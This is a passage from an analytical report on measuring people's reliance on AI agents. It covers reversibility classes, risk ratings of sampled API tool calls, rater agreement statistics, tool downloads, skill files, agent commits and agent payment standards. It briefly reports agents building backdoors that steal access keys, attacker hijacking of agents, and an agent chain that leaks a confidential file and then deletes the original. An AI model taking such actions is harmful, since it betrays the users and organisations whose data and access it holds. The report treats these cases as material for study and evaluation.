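Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of agents into five classes. The examples here are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Searching for a flight |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file with a saved copy |
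| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can enter an account |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to the wrong client fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from both mailboxes.

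A tool's name is often not enough to choose the class. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft. If the draft was in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored it in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If the draft was in an editor with formatting, all three browsers lost it. Undoing an action can also do damage. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight test cases.

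Other schemes use numbers or finer grades. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure agents, gives each kind of action an irreversibility weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.10 for writing to a file if the system keeps old versions, 0.60 if it doesn't, and 0.90 for a completed financial transaction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes. It rates a trade that the bank can still cancel as partially reversible, so the rating may be wrong later the same day, once the bank can no longer cancel the trade.

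Reversibility also seems to matter to users. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the study of 20 students, irreversibility influenced the students more than the stakes did. They knew the agent's emails went to a test account, yet they still objected when it sent one without showing it to them first. Their version of the agent never asked for approval before sending, so they may have been reacting partly to that design.

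### Money, people and setting

Money is an imperfect measure of what is at stake, because 300 euros matters more to a student than to an airline, and many harmful actions have no price. It still seems the easiest measure to use, since payment logs already contain the amount. Companies often use broad categories instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether its models ask for confirmation when they should, in which the main model scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for general confirmations. Such categories are practical for deciding when an agent should ask, but they put buying a coffee and paying a house deposit in the same group.

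*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) splits risk into six parts: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the affected system, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards. One scenario is a request to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another. A rule based only on the command would give both versions the same rating.

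Including review in a measure of stakes makes reliance harder to study. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action beforehand, 52.3% of the cases in which models had acted safely became unsafe. Including review makes sense for a safety test, since a mistake is more dangerous when nobody can stop it. But in a study of reliance, it would make the stakes appear to rise whenever a user turned off approval prompts, even if her agent kept making the same payments. Researchers could then no longer tell whether people check less when more is at stake.

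*Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk framework for firms, counts human oversight twice. It scores potential harm from 1 (looking up information) to 10 (direct access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation"), then scores oversight again on a separate scale. One clear advantage of the framework is that its harm scale has fixed reference points. The manager responsible for the business assigns the score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it, so people who know the system can argue about whether a 7 should be an 8.

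The right weights also depend on who will use the rating. For financial tasks, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* first assigns a weight to irreversibility, then gives half of the remaining weight to attribution (how well anyone can establish what caused a loss) and only a fifth to how far the damage spreads. An insurer needs to know who was at fault for a bad transfer before it pays a claim, but the customer probably cares more about how much money was lost.

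### A million tool calls

The other half of Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest published attempt to rate the stakes of real agent use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Claude read each call together with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no bad consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently.

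Anthropic chose not to define each score in between and relied on Claude's general judgement instead, so that the rating could reflect circumstances nobody had anticipated. The drawback is that the scores work better for comparing actions with each other than as absolute measurements. An action rated 4 should be riskier than one rated 2, but there is no reason to think it is twice as risky.

Anthropic then grouped similar calls and published average scores for some of the groups:

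| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

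Surprisingly, trading cryptocurrency scores much lower than fixing a website. Claude may have scored the trades low because they appeared small or simulated, or a few dangerous trades may have little effect on the average.

Anthropic reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of tool calls, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer.

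These figures are good evidence that most of what agents did through Anthropic's API in late 2025 and early 2026 was low-risk, but much weaker evidence about how people handle consequential actions. Since 73% of calls had a human involved and 27% did not, the published totals would be the same whether people reviewed all of the irreversible actions or none of them. The share of irreversible calls with a human involved would be better evidence about reliance than any of the three figures.

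Claude also cannot always tell whether an action is real. Anthropic cannot confirm whether the trades Claude orders take place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts are security tests. The group with the highest risk score in the table may therefore contain many actions that put nothing at stake.

The 0.8% also depends on what counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of the 536 tools they examined, or 21%, as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because "delete file" and "read file" each appear once in a list of tools, while an agent may read a hundred files for each one it deletes. But Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, and a rater with a narrower definition would find fewer irreversible actions in the same log. When a label is this rare, false positives can also outnumber the real cases even at a low error rate,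 as they do in surveys.

### Where Claude saw humans

When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. In a typical case, a program sends Claude a customer's message to moderate, so the conversation contains a person's words even though nobody is steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If one in five of the "human involved" labels were wrong, for example, the true figure would be about 58% instead of 73%.

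That bound applies only to what is in the record. A company may have its staff review an agent's work in another program, which Anthropic can't see. If a loan officer read every letter there before it went out, those reviews would be missing from the record, so the share of actions that a human checks at some point could be higher than 73%.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks.

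Mistaken labels could account for part of this gap, since moderating a message is a simple task. They are unlikely to account for all of it. If the true rate were 67% for both kinds of task and Claude made no mistakes on the complex ones, it would have to see a human in about 61% of the simple calls that had none, because

0.67 + 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87.

If Claude wrongly saw humans equally often in both kinds of task, the true gap would be wider than 20 points.

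A complex or long task can have low stakes, so the gap doesn't show that people supervise agents less when more is at stake.

### Actions, users and money

Software engineering, with its many small steps, accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. If none of those calls were irreversible, about 1.6% of the remaining calls would be, twice the published figure of 0.8%. Sampling by call also makes it hard to estimate how many people let agents do anything irreversible.

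An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In one month, an agent takes 1,000 actions for ten people. Eight are irreversible bank transfers, and the rest can be reversed.

| Users | Actions in total | Irreversible transfers | Value of transfers | Value of refundable orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 programmer | 640 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| 4 shoppers | 160 | 0 | €0 | €1,000 |
| 4 tenants paying rent | 160 | 4 | €3,000 | €0 |
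| 1 bookkeeper | 40 | 4 | €6,000 | €0 |

Irreversible transfers make up 0.8% of the actions. Five of the ten users (50%) made at least one, and the transfers account for €9,000 of the €10,000 (90%) that passed through the agent.

The share of actions is the right figure for someone designing approval prompts. If the agent asked before every irreversible action, it would interrupt its users eight times in 1,000 actions, few enough that they might read each request. The share of users suits questions about adoption, such as how many people have let an agent do something they can't take back, but it treats a tenant who made one transfer like the bookkeeper who made four, so it doesn't separate a trial from a routine. The share of money is most useful to a bank or an insurer that wants to know how large the losses could be, though it would count a leaked medical record as zero. Here the bookkeeper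 alone accounts for 60% of the money.

The share of actions is also the measure that can most easily change while people entrust the same things to the agent. If the programmer's agent made 1,000 more file edits, the share would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, even though the same five people had made the same eight transfers.

A provider can't recover the share of users from a small random sample of actions either. Suppose it keeps each action in the example with a probability of 10%. On average, 0.8% of the sampled actions will still be irreversible. But each tenant's single transfer has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of catching at least one of the bookkeeper's four is

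1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

On average, the provider would find an irreversible transfer for only about 0.7 of the ten users, so it would report 7% instead of 50%. To estimate the share correctly, it would have to sample users and then review all of each user's actions. The three rates don't measure whether anyone checked the transfers, so a researcher would still need to match the transfers with approval records.

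### Comparing model ratings with human ones

Claude's ratings are only as useful as the evidence that they are right, and simple agreement rates can make that evidence look stronger than it is. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images, had a model judge the user's side of 100 recorded conversations. A human had passed 90 of them and failed 10. The model agreed with the human on 77%, but a rater who passed every conversation without reading it would have agreed on 90%.

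Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this case, chance would produce about 73% agreement, so kappa is only 0.14. The problem is worse for irreversible actions. If they make up 0.8% of a log, a classifier that labeled every action reversible would be right 99.2% of the time.

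The most direct comparison of human and model ratings of stakes covers tools rather than individual calls. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems rate 6,108 tools from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) based on their names and descriptions. All three gave the same rating for about 72% of the tools. The researchers used the middle rating where the three differed by one level, and reviewed larger disagreements themselves. A human expert who had not seen the final labels then rated 150 of the tools, matching the label for 60% and coming within one level for 77%. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger differences more, was 0.36.

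The three AI systems agreed with each other more often than the expert agreed with the result, even though a three-way match is harder to reach than a match between two raters. Agreement among models is a poor substitute for a human check, because models can make the same mistakes. The large disagreements were mostly about tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as more dangerous. With only one expert, we cannot tell whether other people would have agreed with that expert any better.

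*AgentBoundary* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for individual tool calls. People rated the risk of an agent's calls on a four-point scale, and pairs of them gave the same score 91.5% of the time. A model's score was within one point of a human's in 96.7% of comparisons. This is a lenient test, since always choosing the second-safest score would pass unless the human had chosen the most dangerous one. The agreement between people is also less reassuring than it looks, because when they disagreed, they almost always differed by two points or more. Allowing a one-point difference raised their agreement only to 91.7%.

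Some disagreement comes from the definitions. Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels in his and Waghmare's list of tools, which they had drafted with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the list, 67 were higher and six were lower. They differed partly because the rules don't make clear whether a change that sends someone a notification as a side effect counts as irreversible. The comparison shows that even a co-author of the scheme can reach a different answer with it about half the time, but it doesn't show how well people and models agree, because Sufi approved most of his ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

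Models can also err on the high side. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 6 based on whether an action was reversible, reached another party or gave someone new access. Three AI judges scored 188 recorded sessions in which an attacker had tried to hijack an agent, and they matched the score from a program that applied the same scale with fixed rules in 86% to 97% of sessions. Half of the sessions were harmless, which made high agreement easier. When the judges were wrong, they tended to score slightly too high, often because they mistook an ordinary message to an outsider for part of the attack. The results show that the models could follow the scale, but not whether people would agree with it.

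To validate a figure like Anthropic's 0.8%, researchers would have to check both labels separately. Suppose experts read 500 calls that the model labelled irreversible and confirm 400, then read 500 that it labelled reversible and find one mistake. The best estimate of the true rate is

0.8% × 0.80 + 99.2% × 0.002 ≈ 0.84%.

But one mistake in 500 is a very uncertain result, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 1.7%. The experts would need to read thousands of the calls labelled reversible to narrow that range. Anthropic can't simply have staff read its customers' data, though it could ask some customers for permission or use its own employees' sessions.

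### Harm spread over several actions

The top level of the scale is for a chain of harmful actions that get worse, such as sending a confidential file to an attacker and then deleting the original. All three of Owiredu-Ashley's judges scored every such chain as a 4, the level for an action that reaches another party, even though they could see the whole session. Anthropic analysed its API calls one at a time, so Claude had less chance of connecting one action with the next.

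Individually harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. For example, an agent may copy a customer list into a shared folder and later give a supplier access to that folder. Each action is allowed, but together they disclose the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests ways of showing this to the person who approves the last step. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Two screens contained the same facts about the agent's earlier actions, but one listed them by time and the other linked them to their combined consequence.

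A threshold for single payments can miss large totals. If a firm counts a payment as consequential only when it exceeds 100 euros, an agent that pays a supplier 90 euros on each of ten days will have spent 900 euros, and none of the payments will be logged as consequential. Adding up payments to the same recipient over a month would catch this if the log identifies the recipient.

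## Traces outside the agent provider: shared configurations, tool downloads and payments

A provider's logs cover only its own product, and the provider decides what to publish from them. OpenAI can't see what a Codex user does in Claude Code. A regulator who wants to know how many agents can move money would have to combine figures that each company defines differently and that outsiders can't check. Agents also leave traces outside these logs. Developers publish tools and instruction files for agents, registries count the downloads, and payment companies are starting to mark agents' purchases. Anyone can recount the public traces, but a published tool or file is less direct evidence of what an agent does than a log entry.

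### Tools that people download

In *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute studied agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools come in packages called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. A calendar package, for example, might contain one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them. Stein found 73,338 possible packages on GitHub and the Smithery registry, and kept the 19,388 that a language model confirmed as real and that clearly described their tools. These packages contained 177,436 tools.

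The model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools fetch or read information, such as ticket prices. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. Human raters agreed with the model's choice in 81% of cases.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. The download counts come from the main registries for JavaScript and Python software, which had figures for 3,854 of the packages.

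However, download counts don't measure how often agents call each tool. The registries count installations of a package, and Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool inside it. Suppose 100 developers install a search package with four perception tools, and another 100 install a browser package with 15 action tools and five perception tools. By this method, action tools account for 1,500 of 2,400 uses, or 62.5%, even if the second group's agents only read web pages and the true share is zero.

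Downloads can also rise without any new users, because a developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine for every test may install the same package each time. Download counts exclude tools that run on remote servers and those that a chatbot company has already connected for its customers. The trend also depends heavily on a few popular packages. The top 1% of packages accounted for 79% of downloads from the JavaScript registry and 43% from the Python one, so mislabeling one popular package could shift the result.

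Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are piloting, not what they use routinely. The rise to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but it doesn't show how often the agents act or whether anyone depends on the results.

Stein also estimated the stakes of the tools from the jobs they support. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation and uses a survey to score, from 0 to 100, how much workers' decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. A language model matched each tool to a task, and the tool received the score of that task's occupation. Stein called scores below 50 low-stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations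 than expected from the general pattern.

Unlike Anthropic's risk ratings, which describe individual actions, this score describes a job. Doctors make life-and-death decisions, but the medical tools in the dataset typically did things like processing images, not authorising prescriptions. A file-editing tool with a medium score could erase a company's only copy of its accounts. The score can help researchers decide which tools to examine first, but it can't identify consequential actions.

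### Watching for payment tools

As a trial for UK financial authorities, Stein tracked packages that deal with payments and had a model rate each from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the package can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Read information, such as past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency |

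The number of payment packages rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold in that time, so payment packages seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else, and their rise alone doesn't show that developers were turning towards payments. A growing supply of tools is also weaker evidence of demand than it used to be, because AI has made tools easier to produce. The share of new packages with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62% over the same period.

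Even a score of 4 describes only the software, not how much freedom users give it, and some users may never put money in the wallet.

The count is more useful as an early warning. A developer published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Regulators who notice a similar burst of activity around bank transfers could ask companies for interviews and usage data before the practice becomes common. Stein recommends starting with public tools in this way, then moving on to more detailed sources.

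General-purpose tools will make the method less informative, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or pay a bill. Stein suggests also tracking the instruction files that tell agents how to do particular jobs.

### Instruction files as commitments

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), of the South Korean university KAIST, use such files to estimate which occupations' tasks people delegate. They studied "skills", which are like the saved instructions in Codex. Each skill has a short description of a job and detailed directions for doing it.

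The researchers argue that a skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat. Asking a chatbot to check a payslip takes a few seconds, and no one can tell from a log whether the person was curious or depended on the answer. Someone who writes a skill for checking payslips has to specify the goal and the procedure in advance, which they treat as a commitment to hand the job over.

Lee and colleagues call this "delegated exposure" and treat it as the innermost of four layers. For payroll, *capability* exposure means that AI could calculate wages, *availability* exposure means that a usable product does so, *observed* exposure means that people use AI for payroll in practice, and *delegated* exposure means that they have built it into how they do the work. Each layer should be smaller than the one before.

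They began with nearly 3.8 million public skill files on GitHub and removed those they could not use:

| Files remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected in July 2026 | 3,797,117 |
| With content that the researchers could retrieve | 1,880,327 |
| With instructions and a long enough description | 1,348,306 |
| With a description in English | 1,190,508 |
| Related to work, without duplicate descriptions | 887,568 |

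A language model then turned each description and each of 17,951 job tasks from O\*NET into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the researchers could calculate how closely each file matched each task. A task's score is its average similarity to all 887,568 files. An occupation's score, which they call the Agentic Adoption Index, is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance to the job.

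Suppose an office clerk has two tasks. Keeping accounts has an importance of 4 and an average similarity of 0.18, and greeting visitors has an importance of 2 and a similarity of 0.06. The clerk's index is

(4 × 0.18 + 2 × 0.06) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.14.

Lee and colleagues intend the index only for comparing occupations, so the clerk's score does not mean that people have delegated 14% of that work. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

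The averaging creates a more serious problem. If 1,000 people wrote skills for one particular tax form, and each had a similarity of 0.9 to the matching task instead of 0.1, the task's score would rise by only

1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 887,568 ≈ 0.0009.

The index mostly reflects how much a task's wording resembles the typical skill file. This may be why industrial production managers, whose work involves a lot of planning and monitoring, rank above database administrators. If a thousand people set up agents for a task, its score would hardly change. Counting the files that closely match each task would measure delegation more directly.

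Comparing the index with other measures raises the same doubt. Its rank correlation was 0.56 with a measure of capability, 0.47 with one of availability, and only 0.26 with one of observed use. If delegation were a deeper form of use, the correlation with observed use should be the strongest. Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to write a skill only where AI can do the job reliably, but will try a chatbot on anything. The observed measure, which comes from Claude, is also near zero for at least half of all occupations, so it can't rank those occupations well. But the results would look much the same if the index only measured what AI could do. Lee and colleagues write that at this early stage it captures agents' potential to take over tasks more than how far an occupation currently uses AI.

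### Copied, unused and private files

Even with a better index, a shared file would be uncertain evidence that someone had delegated a task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people publish skills partly to demonstrate what agents can do. A programmer may write one for drafting wills as a demonstration, even if no lawyer has ever used it. The file shows its intended task but not its author's occupation, so the study can't really answer the question in its title.

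Copying also makes these counts hard to interpret. The 3.8 million files came from 195,841 accounts, or about 19 per account, and many people may have copied whole collections without using most of the files. Lee and colleagues removed duplicate descriptions, which prevents one popular collection from dominating the index. But a skill that 10,000 people copied and use daily then counts the same as one that only its author ever opened.

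The data include no private files. A bank that has an agent release payments is unlikely to publish the agent's instructions, so the most consequential skills may be the least visible. Lee and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with about 53,000 skills from a marketplace run by Manus, an agent company. That makes an error specific to GitHub less likely, but the marketplace also contains only files that people chose to share.

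Writing a skill may also become a weaker sign of commitment, since an agent can write one in seconds. To find out whether files accompany delegated work, researchers need to look for traces of the work itself.

### Agents' work in public code

Such a test is possible with software projects on GitHub, which record each saved set of changes, called a commit. Many coding agents add their name to the commits they help write. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 active projects for these names, for files that configure or guide agents, and for other traces such as labels on proposed changes. It excluded small projects and those with fewer than ten stars (roughly GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

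By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or listed them among files to keep out of the public record. Another 12,951 had no such files but had commits by agents. Together they make up 22.2% of all the projects.

Robbes and colleagues also made a higher estimate, because people can turn off the traces. Only 61% of the projects in the first group had visible agent commits. If agents' commits are equally hard to detect in projects without agent files, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220, and total adoption is

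(15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 28.7%.

They call this a very rough approximation. Projects that hide their agent files may also be more likely to hide their agent commits, so even the higher figure may be too low.

These results partly test the idea that adding an agent file shows a commitment to using the agent. Among the 12,861 projects with visible agent files, about 35% had no visible agent commits. Some of those files were probably abandoned experiments, but others belonged to developers who used an agent and committed the changes under their own names. In projects with visible agent commits, the amount of guidance written for agents was almost unrelated to their share of the work (a correlation of at most 0.1), so elaborate instructions are a poor sign that an agent does much of the work.

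Changes to the files may be better evidence of continued use. In about 22% of the projects with visible files, people never changed the files after adding them. In about 14%, they made more than 20 additions or changes. Someone who keeps correcting an agent's instructions has probably noticed how the agent responds to them, though some agents update these files themselves.

Robbes and colleagues also sorted projects by the share of commits that agents had helped write since the project first used an agent. The table covers projects with at least ten commits since then and at least one commit by an agent.

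| Level | Agents' share of commits | Projects with agent files | Projects without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Under 1% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Limited | 1–5% | 30.8% | 37.0% |
| Consistent | 5–20% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| Pervasive | Over 20% | 24.0% | 15.0% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of 8,812 and 9,640 projects. About 3,550 projects were therefore at the pervasive level, or 2.8% of all those studied. "22% of projects have adopted coding agents" and "agents help write more than a fifth of the changes in 3% of projects" are both fair summaries, but the second is much more informative about how far people have handed work over.

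Two researchers checked about 400 detected traces of each kind (files, commits and proposed changes) and found that at most 2% of any kind were clearly wrong, though some others were borderline. Undercounting is probably the larger error. The method can also overcount, because when an agent had helped with a proposed set of changes, Robbes and colleagues credited it with all the commits in that set by the same author.

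Unlike a download or a skill file, a commit is a finished piece of work. But it may be a corrected spelling mistake or a change to a program that handles hospital records, and an agent's name on it doesn't show whether a person read the code first.

### Marking a purchase as an agent's

Payment records could show more about the stakes of agents' actions than public code does. But card systems are designed for a person to be present at an online purchase, so their records do not reliably show whether a person or an agent made it. Payment companies are now trying to record whether an agent made the purchase and what the buyer had authorised it to do.

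Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how a shop can identify an AI agent. An agent that Visa has approved attaches a digital signature to its requests to the shop's website. The shop uses the agent's public key to check that the request came from that agent and that nobody has altered it. Further signatures can identify the customer and cover the payment. The first signature appears before any sale, so a count of signed requests would measure visits, including those in which the agent only compared prices.

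Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records the authorisation in two signed "mandates". The checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the payment mandate proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it. A code calculated from the basket's contents links the two mandates, and each produces a receipt. In a dispute, the parties can use all four documents together to establish what the buyer approved.

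Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard that the company developed with Google, has a similar chain of signatures. It separates two kinds of purchase:

| | Immediate | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The exact goods and price | Limits, such as a budget and a shop |
| What the agent does | Passes on the order | Chooses the goods and completes the purchase |
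| Example | Three particular tennis balls for $5.99 | A racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop |
| How long the approval lasts | About 15 minutes | From 24 hours to 30 days |

The distinction between immediate and delegated purchases is the most useful one in these standards for studying reliance. Under Mastercard's definition, an immediate purchase involves no delegation because the buyer has already made the decision. A total for "agent payments" that combined both kinds could grow quickly even if nobody let an agent choose anything.

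The record has limits even for autonomous purchases. Software can enforce the budget and the choice of shop, but the draft treats the product's brand, colour and size as background information. The software would therefore block an over-budget $400 racket but not a $200 racket in the wrong size. An authorisation may also never lead to a purchase, for example when an agent watches for a price that the shop never offers. Researchers should therefore count completed payments rather than authorisations.

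Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard's record links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase, but that each company sees only the parts it needs, to protect privacy. A bank may know that an agent spent $280 without knowing whether it bought a refundable racket or a non-refundable ticket. A researcher would often need data from both the bank and the shop to judge the stakes.

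### Why the totals will be incomplete

Card networks do not yet have a common way to mark agent purchases. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages shared specifications for card payments, published a draft framework in September for tracking what buyers have authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three acceptable purchases, a fourth may exceed the limit even if it looks fine on its own. Under the proposal, authorised companies could look up the buyer's instructions and track such limits across purchases.

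EMVCo may consider a shared "Agentic Transaction Indicator" for later publications, which would show that an agent had acted for the buyer. Until the networks agree on one, each can define agent payments differently, so adding their totals together could be misleading.

Some purchases will also carry no mark. An agent that operates an ordinary browser can fill in the same payment form as a person, and Stein notes that websites can't easily tell the two apart. As browser tools spread, agent purchases may therefore become more common and harder to count. The *Agentic Payment Protocol* also notes that when the buyer approves the exact basket, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the special procedure. Counts of marked payments could then miss many of the purchases in which people keep the final say, and so overstate the share of autonomous purchases.

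Early tests show that marking can work. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic payment transactions across Latin America*, shops, banks and Mastercard could all see that an AI agent had started the purchases, which Mastercard says included groceries, books and make-up. The payments were real, but they took place in controlled environments with the cardholders' full consent, so they don't show how many customers would let an agent shop for them.

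### Completed and "influenced" purchases

Much larger figures usually measure something other than completed agent purchases, in which the agent places the order and the payment goes through. When Mastercard announced Australia's first fully authenticated agent purchases, it also cited research suggesting that agents "could influence" 55% of the country's consumer transactions by 2030, worth up to A$670 billion. That is a forecast, and AI may only have given advice in an "influenced" purchase.

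The gap between the two can be very large. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders in a month, each worth €100:

| What AI did | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Advised the customer at some point | 300 | €30,000 |
| Placed the order | 20 | €2,000 |
| Placed it when the buyer had approved only limits | 5 | €500 |

Each row includes the orders in the row below it. A company could describe any of the three amounts as sales through AI, although the first is 60 times the last. The first is also the hardest to measure, because the shop sees at most that a customer arrived through a link in a chatbot. It can't tell whether she would have bought the same thing without the chatbot.

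Shops have other information that agent providers may lack, such as whether customers return what an agent ordered. A card's issuing bank can see a customer's payments across many shops and, if agents' purchases carry a common mark, across many agents. It could report how many cardholders let an agent buy within limits in a given month, how many did so again the next month, and how many disputed a payment. These counts would measure repeated use with real money at stake, without depending on any one agent provider's logs. But a low rate of disputes, like a firm's low rate of reversals, could also mean that people didn't check what the agent did.

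## Telling trial use from consequential delegation

A single indicator can rank people incorrectly by how much they rely on an agent. Suppose three people use an agent over six months. A diner has it book one restaurant table and never uses it again. An analyst has it prepare figures on most working days, then redoes all of them herself. A shop owner has it pay about 40 supplier invoices a month. The agent asks her to approve each month's batch, and she taps "approve" without opening it.

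| User | Days of use | Work done on auto-approval | Unchecked consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Analyst | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| Shop owner | 6 | 0% | 240 |

The analyst ranks first by frequency and the diner last. The diner ranks first by auto-approval, because his booking app never required his approval, and the shop owner ranks last. She ranks first only by unchecked consequential actions. That column is the most informative about reliance, but it is also the hardest to fill in. The agent's provider can count days of use and look up settings. To count the shop owner's unchecked payments, it would also have to judge the stakes of each one and find out whether she had read the invoices in another program.

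### Combining the indicators

The simplest way to combine indicators is a fixed rule. For example, a researcher might count someone as a consequential delegator if an agent took consequential actions for her in at least three of the past six months, and she checked fewer than half of those actions in time to stop or reverse them. Only the shop owner qualifies. The rule is easy to explain, and heavy use can't make up for failing either condition. But it assumes the cut-offs mark real differences between people. Someone who once let an agent wire a house deposit unchecked would not qualify, although she had more at stake in that one payment than the shop owner has in most months.

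*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) shows how a rule can misclassify people. Students rated statements about four ways of relying on AI, and the rule assigned each student to the type with the highest average rating, provided it was at least 5 out of 7. All 382 students reached that threshold for at least one type, and the rule labelled 34% "strategic", 31% "instrumental", 30% "dialogic" and 4.5% "dependent". Yet in the interview-style part of the research, 13% of respondents said they refused to use AI on principle. The rule could not identify them because their scores looked like those of light strategic users.

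Researchers can test a rule for separating trial use from consequential delegation by moving its cut-offs slightly and seeing whether the results change much. They can also interview people from both groups without knowing how the rule classified each person.

A rule for firms should classify each agent system individually, since one company can have both a harmless pilot and an agent that pays wages. The rule also needs questions that ask about each of its conditions separately. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, included "Yes, and follows it" as an answer option about the company's AI policy. Someone who knew the policy but ignored it had no suitable answer, so no rule could identify such people from the responses.

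A weighted score adds the indicators up instead. To score the three users, divide each column by its highest value, so that every indicator runs from 0 to 1, then take a weighted average:

| User | Equal weights | 60% on unchecked actions, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Diner | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Analyst | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Shop owner | 0.35 | 0.61 |

With equal weights, the analyst looks like the heaviest delegator, and the shop owner ranks barely ahead of a man who booked one table. Both columns use the same data, so the choice of weights determines who ranks first. Adding the indicators also assumes that more of one can compensate for less of another. This is usually wrong for reliance, because an analyst who redoes all the agent's work does not rely on it, however often she uses it. Multiplying the number of consequential actions by the share left unchecked avoids this problem,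 because the result is zero if either is zero.

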